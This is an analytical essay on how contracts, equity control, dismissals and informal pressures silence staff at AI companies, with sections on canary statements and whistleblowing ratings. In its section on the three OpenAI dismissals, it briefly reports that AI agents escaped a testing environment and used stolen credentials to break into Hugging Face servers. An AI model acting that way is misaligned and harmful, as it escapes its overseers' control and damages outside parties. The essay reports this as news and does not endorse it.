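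None of this proves that OpenAI designed its rules to silence critics. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over sales of their equity. OpenAI changed the rules within two weeks of the story, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

| | Earlier rules | Rules announced in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
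| Limit per seller | $2 million for former staff and $10 million for current staff, in at least two sales | The same for both |
| Former staff at competitors | Outside the official sale | Same as other former staff |
| Forced buyback at fair market value | At OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI will not enforce it and will revise its documents |
| Priority | Current staff usually sold months earlier | Current staff come first if sellers offer more than investors want |
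| Donating shares to charity, with tax benefits | Former staff could miss out | Not addressed |

The equal limits and the end of forced buybacks help critics most. Giving current staff priority could reduce how much former staff sell, but it affects loyal former staff as much as critics. The main gap in the reported rules is the lack of a promise not to exclude people for breaking a company policy. A former employee whom OpenAI accused of breaching confidentiality might still have reason to worry.

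### What later sales and a stock-market listing changed

OpenAI appears to have kept to the new rules. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic might now be able to sell any OpenAI shares they owned. If people running a direct competitor can take part in these sales, an ordinary critic has less to fear. Fortune (2025) reported plans for another sale, of about $6 billion, that would also be open to former staff. Former staff also took part in the $7 billion sale of 2026. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that OpenAI bought those shares itself instead of bringing in outside investors. No critic appears to have complained publicly of being excluded from a sale since the rules changed.

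Each share sale also reduces the company's leverage over the people who took part. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* describes a sale in which about 600 people sold shares and roughly 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. Someone who has sold $30 million in shares can afford to miss the next sale. A junior researcher who left before selling anything is in a much weaker position, and OpenAI still decides when the next sale happens.

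Anthropic has lost most of this power by going public. On its first day of trading, current and former staff, along with consultants and some directors and officers, could sell a total of up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $28 billion at the closing price two days later. Lock-up agreements, which stop shareholders from selling for a set period after a listing, cover much of the rest and expire in stages over the following year. The prospectus sets out the schedule, so Anthropic would find it hard to delay one critic's sale unnoticed.

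Even after a company lists its stock, employees who hold shares still have an interest in the price. By Compton's figures, the average Anthropic employee holds about $44 million of equity, so a scandal that lowered the share price by 1% would cost that person about $440,000. This gives employees a reason to stay quiet that the company does not impose and cannot release them from.

Current employees lose their unvested equity if they leave for any reason, so saying something that might get them fired can be expensive. At OpenAI's average of $1.5 million a year in stock-based pay, someone with two years of grants still to vest could lose about $3 million. Coxon accepted this kind of loss when he left Anthropic after four months, which he told Mills was two months before any of his equity would have vested. Anthropic therefore took nothing he had already earned, whereas OpenAI had threatened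 to take equity that Kokotajlo had already earned. Coxon said that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, and he criticised OpenAI just as sharply while it controlled the market for his shares.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Releasing former staff from non-disparagement agreements does not protect an employee who fears dismissal. The most important recent case is the firing of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026, although the reasons for it remain in dispute.

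It followed a bad summer for OpenAI. In July the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, published a detailed report in late August. Balesni worked on the investigation with Korbak, METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

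OpenAI first said that the three fired researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face hack. In a public statement on 9 October, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

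The researchers had given their side the day before, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual accounts differ a good deal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, he had tried to follow company policies as they stood, and close contact with METR was essential to building trust.
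- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that humans can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice misbehaviour. The letter says that he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.
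- Wang's explanation has nothing to do with outside evaluators. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. It did not, and her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking information for a September article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their work. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors and to state clearly how employees may work with such groups.

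Outsiders cannot check much of this because OpenAI has not published its investigation or said what information was involved or who received it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure, which could be a legitimate secret. Korbak may have broken a clear rule, or OpenAI may have applied one retroactively. Balesni's managers may have supported his project without approving everything he shared. Korbak's messages to METR might settle part of the argument, but his confidentiality agreement probably prevents him from publishing them.

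The law might not help the researchers even if their account is right. Congressman Greg Casar said that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, was more cautious. He said that California law protects employees from dismissal for reporting to the government or inside the company, but generally not for disclosures to the press or "private third parties". He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not make the firings right, and that he would withhold judgment until he knew what the researchers had shared and with whom.

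Bullock's point is a problem for outside evaluators such as METR, which need candid answers from people who understand the systems. An employee who says too much to METR may have less legal protection than one who writes to the attorney general. If METR asked a safety researcher about the five days of testing, the researcher would want written permission before answering, and might decide that a vague answer was safer.

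The case also contains some evidence in OpenAI's favour. Within about a week of losing their jobs, all three publicly criticised the company under their own names, and it responded with a statement on X. Anyone who had signed the exit papers of early 2024 would have risked their vested units by making such criticism. The three have not said what they signed on leaving, but their letter is the kind of criticism the release was meant to allow.

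### Earlier dismissals

OpenAI has fired people who worked on safety. In April 2024, shortly before the dispute over exit agreements, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what information was involved (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him instead of warning him because of a memo he had written about security. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plans for erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO.

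Six dismissals in two and a half years are not many at a company of several thousand people, and some or all may have been justified. Outsiders and colleagues cannot easily tell, because a company can nearly always give a reason other than speech and often cannot publish the evidence without exposing confidential or personal information. Wang thought the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. That may be unfair to the company, but an employee who half believes it will be more careful about what they say.

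### Friends, references and the next job

Some people stay quiet to protect their careers, even without any threat from the company. AI safety is a small field, and its researchers move between the same few employers. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni had helped found the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A researcher who accuses a company of rushing its tests may later need a reference from a former manager there, or apply to an evaluator that depends on the company for access. OpenAI gave METR and another group, Redwood Research, only six days inside the company after the Hugging Face hack. An evaluator that wants more time on its next visit might hesitate to hire one of OpenAI's best-known critics.

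Friendship and loyalty can keep staff quiet just as effectively. The person who shortened the tests may be a friend, or may have been under pressure from someone else. Many staff also joined because they believed in the company's mission. The three researchers were marched out of the building, Korbak by a security guard, yet they still wrote that the mission had been central to their lives and that they had the utmost respect for their former colleagues. People who feel this way may prefer to raise a problem privately, or may worry that public criticism will help a less careful competitor.

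Former employees may still fear a lawsuit after the company releases them from a non-disparagement agreement. They may not trust a company memo, or may be unsure whether they would be sharing an opinion or revealing a confidential fact. Legal advice costs money, so they may choose to say nothing.

There is little direct evidence of how much these pressures matter, because people who stay silent rarely explain why. The pressures are clearly not overwhelming, since Evan Hubinger and other Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. Competition between employers also makes speaking out easier, because a critic of one company may be welcome at another, as Todor Markov was at Anthropic. Informal pressures also exist at careful companies, where friendships may be even stronger, so their presence is poor evidence about any particular employer.

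### Why a careful company keeps its secrets

A company has good reasons to keep its confidentiality agreements after it drops a ban on criticism. William Saunders's warning to senators about OpenAI's access controls was in the public interest, but instructions for bypassing those controls would have helped a thief. A laboratory's training methods are worth a great deal to competitors, and the results of a dangerous-capability test might show criminals what a model can do for them. Users' private data also needs protection.

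This is a strong reply, so outsiders should not count an ordinary confidentiality agreement against a company, because careful and careless companies both need one. But the agreements usually cover much more than this reply justifies. For example, the same contract that protects a company's code can stop staff from revealing that a test lasted five days, even though a thief or competitor would gain nothing useful from knowing that.

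Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing facts without giving every employee the right to publish them. In its report on the Hugging Face hack, METR disclosed more than a former employee could safely have revealed. But OpenAI chose to give METR access and decided how long it would last, so outside evaluation is least dependable at the companies with the most to hide.

### Which restraints weaken the release most

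Confidentiality agreements weaken the release most. They cover all staff, usually have no end date, and stop people from sharing the facts an outsider would need to tell a justified accusation from a grudge. They are also especially easy for a careless company to defend, because every respectable competitor uses the same contract.

Fear of dismissal also keeps staff quiet. It affects only current employees, whom the exit clause never bound, but they know the most about the models a company is building now. By the time they leave and can speak more freely, a rushed test they could have reported may be a year old.

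A company's control over share sales used to be one of the main things that could keep staff quiet after a release. In May 2024, it could have made OpenAI's release almost meaningless for anyone whose wealth was in OpenAI units. Since then, OpenAI has treated former staff much more equally and Anthropic has gone public, so this control now matters mainly to people who hold unsold equity in a private company and fear being accused of breaking a policy.

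Restraints that look modest can add up. Suppose confidentiality hides 40% of the damaging matters at the careless company, and fear of losing money or work keeps people quiet about a fifth of the rest. The share that still comes out is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the company's expected loss falls from 60 to 28.8, just below the benefit of 30. Neither restraint would be enough alone, but together they mean a careless company gains by releasing its staff.

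A company that wanted its release to be a more credible signal could narrow its confidentiality agreement to let former staff reveal how long safety tests lasted, who approved the launch and whether the company followed its own published rules. The agreement could still protect code, security measures and dangerous results. A careful company would risk little by allowing this, but a former researcher at a careless one could tell a newspaper that safety tests had lasted only five days.

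## Whether outsiders can tell who is free to speak

Outsiders can credit a company for freeing its staff to speak only if they can tell that it has done so. Hidden clauses make this difficult, because a former employee who stays silent could be content or could be bound by a contract. Announcing a release doesn't fully remove the doubt, since the public can't see who received a release letter, and the contract may forbid anyone who didn't get one to say so.

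### A list of 500 possible signers

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared on LessWrong on 30 May 2024, a week after OpenAI's memo to its former staff. To find out whom the company had released, its writers compiled an incomplete list of former employees, partly from the records of a project called AI Watch. They estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the exit agreement, but only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them.

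OpenAI may have freed more than 1% of signers. The larger number was of people who had left, some of whom had never signed. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused, and Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, was one of several others who either hadn't signed or had never received the offer. The smaller number included only people who had chosen to announce their release.

The writers were most worried about former employees who now evaluated AI companies or worked on AI policy. They named senior people at the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and at the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research. They thought it would be hard to trust an evaluator who was legally forbidden to criticise a leading AI company. But they did not know whether any of these people was bound by a non-disparagement agreement, and invited them to say. They removed four people from this part of the list after hearing from them.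 Three said they had never signed an agreement, and Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, said OpenAI had recently released her from hers.

Jacob Hilton, who had been under the clause, thought the worry was overstated. He argued that people in these jobs usually avoid attacking companies in public anyway because they want to look impartial, and that several of the jobs require them to give up their shares. Another commenter replied that an evaluation especially critical of OpenAI might count as disparagement. Hilton was probably right that few evaluators felt constrained in their daily work. But anyone relying on an evaluation would want to know if its author had secretly promised not to disparage the company. Hilton agreed that OpenAI should have let people disclose the agreement.

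### Evidence that the release was wide

Kelsey Piper, the journalist who broke the story, wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted". About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release later told her that OpenAI had freed them. She saw no reason OpenAI would have singled them out, and many others told her that they had been freed too. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the release email.

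Her sample was informal, and people who still had to keep the agreement secret were the least likely to contact a journalist. The sample is still much better evidence than the count of five, because she asked people directly instead of waiting for announcements. Most ordinary former employees were probably free to speak.

The position of two other groups was less clear. OpenAI did not reliably email people who had signed before 2019, although Piper said it reliably released those who wrote to its human resources department. Someone who left in 2018 and never heard about this could still believe the clause applied. The second group had mutual clauses, which OpenAI left out of its release. Piper said this group included Ilya Sutskever and probably the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI. Hilton guessed there were only a handful of others. OpenAI confirmed in a survey for the Future of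 Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that some mutual agreements still existed, but did not say how many or with whom.

Even people who had been released could find it awkward to say so. One commenter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to acknowledge publicly that they had received the release email, but realised that the secrecy term still forbade any mention of the old clause. The commenter asked OpenAI for permission and got it, but others may not have asked. One release email lifted only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, while another said OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. Barnes was unsure of the legal status of hers, because the original contract required both sides to sign any change.

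Hilton suggested more ordinary reasons for the lack of announcements. Some people were still deciding what to say, some did not want to be part of a controversy, and many did not want to criticise their old employer anyway. A company can therefore genuinely release many former employees without many of them announcing it.

### How a canary statement works

The post took its name from the warrant canary. American intelligence agencies can make a telecommunications company hand over customers' data and forbid it to reveal the order. Some companies therefore published a sentence saying they had never received such an order. If one came, the company could delete the sentence, and attentive readers would guess why.

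A former employee's canary might read "I am under no agreement I cannot mention". Someone under a hidden clause can't honestly write this, but can stay quiet without breaking the agreement. One such statement shows only that its writer is free, but if most of a team make it, the few who don't stand out. A canary is also more specific than general praise. Neel Nanda could honestly say that he had nothing to warn about at Anthropic while a hidden clause bound him, but he could not honestly have signed a canary.

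The method needs many people to take part, and those who don't may simply dislike publicity. It also has less legal protection than a warrant canary. One commenter noted that the US government has much less power to compel speech than to forbid it, but that the same limit may not apply to private contracts. A company could try to add a clause requiring signers to deny that the clause exists. A court might well refuse to enforce it, and suing someone for declining to lie would look terrible, but a nervous signer might not want to risk a lawsuit.

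Some people may also be wrong about what they signed. Hilton thought some former OpenAI staff might never have noticed the non-disparagement clause. Statements can go out of date too, since someone who writes one in June can accept a severance deal with a hidden clause in July. People should therefore date their canaries and repeat them after any new agreement.

Finally, the statement covers only secret agreements. A researcher under an ordinary confidentiality agreement could truthfully sign it and still be unable to share any evidence. Barnes thought confidentiality agreements and companies' informal power over researchers prevented more criticism than non-disparagement clauses did. She had assumed her own clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism.

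### An illustration with ten silent leavers

Suppose, for illustration, that ten people have left a company's safety team, and all of them know how it tested its models. If they are free to speak, each will publicly criticise the company with probability 0.2 if it is careless and 0.02 if it is careful. (The earlier cost model used company-wide probabilities instead.) An outsider who thinks the company is equally likely to be careful or careless hears nothing from any of them.

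If all ten are free and decide independently, the probability that they all stay silent is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 at a careless company and 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817 at a careful one.

The probability that the company is careful is then 0.817 ÷ (0.817 + 0.107), or about 88%, so silence from people known to be free to speak is fairly good news.

Now suppose that at either kind of company there is a 50% chance that a hidden clause binds all ten people. Bound people always stay silent, so the probability of silence becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.107 ≈ 0.554 at the careless company and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.817 ≈ 0.909 at the careful one. If all ten stay silent, the outsider can be only about 62% confident that the company is careful.

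| What the outsider knows about the ten | Chance the company is careful |
|---|---|
| All are free and decide independently | 88% |
| Five are free, and there is a 50% chance that the other five are bound | 80% |
| There is a 50% chance that all ten are bound | 62% |
| All are free but act as one | 55% |
| The chance that all are bound is 75% if the company is careless and 25% if it is careful | 53% |

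As the second row shows, if five of the ten confirm through canary statements that they are free, the outsider recovers most of the lost confidence, even without learning anything new about the other five.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. People who worked on the same team saw the same events, and they probably still talk to each other. They may consult the same lawyer or be waiting for the same share sale. Critics also tend to come forward together, as the thirteen signatories of the Right to Warn letter did. In the extreme case where all ten would either speak or stay silent together, their silence is no stronger evidence than one person's, and the outsider's confidence rises only from 50% to 55%.

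The figure of 0.2 may also be too high. Few former OpenAI staff publicly confirmed even their own release, a much smaller step than accusing the company of wrongdoing. If a free leaver from a careless company had a 0.05 probability of speaking out, silence from ten independent leavers would raise the outsider's confidence only to about 58%. Outsiders should therefore be cautious about treating silence as praise, even when they are sure that no leaver is bound by an agreement.

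### What the published ratings measure

Two organisations rate how AI companies treat staff who raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items. One item is whether the company explicitly says that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. The table compares the latest results, from July 2026, with those from two earlier editions, the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (July 2025) and its November 2025 successor.

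| Company | Policy score, July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 | Contract exceptions, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 7 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Alibaba and Mistral each scored 0.5 overall in the latest edition, while DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The leaders' scores have risen, although some of the increase may come from changes in the scoring or from better information. For example, OpenAI's score rose during 2025, before the company published its revised policy in January 2026.

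Google's 9 for contract exceptions shows how easily outsiders could misread these scores. A few months later, the company's London researchers were complaining about lifetime non-disparagement clauses. The high score and the clauses are compatible, because a company can protect reports to managers and regulators while banning public criticism. Google DeepMind had told the institute, in answers published as *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that its agreements limited public disclosure. But the survey asked about non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses together, so readers could not tell whether the answer included a lifetime ban on criticism.

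In answer to the same question, Anthropic said it had no such restrictions that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. It presumably has confidentiality agreements, so it either read the question narrowly or believes its agreements would not deter anyone. OpenAI gave the most informative answer, saying that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures and that it had non-disparagement clauses only in mutual agreements. A better survey would have separate questions about each type of clause and about how many people are still bound.

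Meta's policy score more than doubled between the last two editions while the company was still enforcing its non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams. The institute's expert reviewers took this into account in a broader grade for governance and accountability, where Meta got a D+, compared with a B for Anthropic, a C for OpenAI and a C- for Google DeepMind. That grade covers how companies have treated staff, which makes it more useful than the policy score. But it depends on incidents becoming public, and a well-hidden clause may never lead to a public incident. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had no reported incidents. The institute acknowledges it can't independently verify what companies tell it.

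AIWI's *AI Companies* rates companies only on how open they are about their whistleblowing systems. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its full whistleblowing policy, and Level 2 by also publishing evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports and complaints of retaliation, even if the results are terrible. OpenAI was the first of the leading AI companies to publish its policy. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but kept its broader whistleblowing policy private. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised Anthropic for acting without pressure from a scandal or regulators. The claim about regulators is debatable, since California's SB 53 was due to take effect two weeks later.

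No AI company had reached Level 2 by then, although AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for more openness.

### Contracts, permission and audits

Companies could settle many of these doubts by publishing their standard employment, severance and exit contracts. AIWI argues that whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets, and most contract templates shouldn't either. Publication would have exposed OpenAI's ban on criticism years before Piper did. But it would not reveal individually negotiated deals, and older contracts might differ from the current template, so OpenAI's mutual non-disparagement clauses could easily remain hidden.

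Permission to disclose covers those cases better. A company can announce that anyone who has ever signed an agreement with it may reveal any non-disparagement clause and its wording. A journalist could then ask a former researcher and expect an honest answer. Anthropic's scaling policy already requires its non-disparagement agreements to let people disclose that the clause exists. But someone still has to ask, and the former employee may prefer not to reply.

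An outside auditor with access to all signed agreements could count the people still bound, confirm that the company had sent each release letter, and publish the totals without naming anyone. It could also survey former staff anonymously, in case the company had left some contracts out of the files. Anthropic has promised "both internal and external reviews" of compliance with its policy on reporting breaches, but AIWI had no details of what they would cover. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies zero for independent certification of their whistleblowing systems. Even certification might reveal little about contracts unless the auditor had specifically checked them.

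Barnes supported another idea that would make it less important to know who is free to speak. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a particular level of risk, and let employees attach public corrections anonymously. If it marked the claim that it had tested a model for four weeks, someone on the team could add that the tests had lasted five days. The company would have to exempt these corrections from its confidentiality agreements. It would also have to let someone else run the system, because staff would not trust it to protect their identities or to publish corrections that embarrassed it.

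Permission to disclose is the easiest of these measures to adopt, since it takes one public statement and exposes no technical secrets. OpenAI could begin with its mutual non-disparagement clauses. It would keep its protection from criticism, and the public would at least learn which of its former leaders had agreed not to criticise it.
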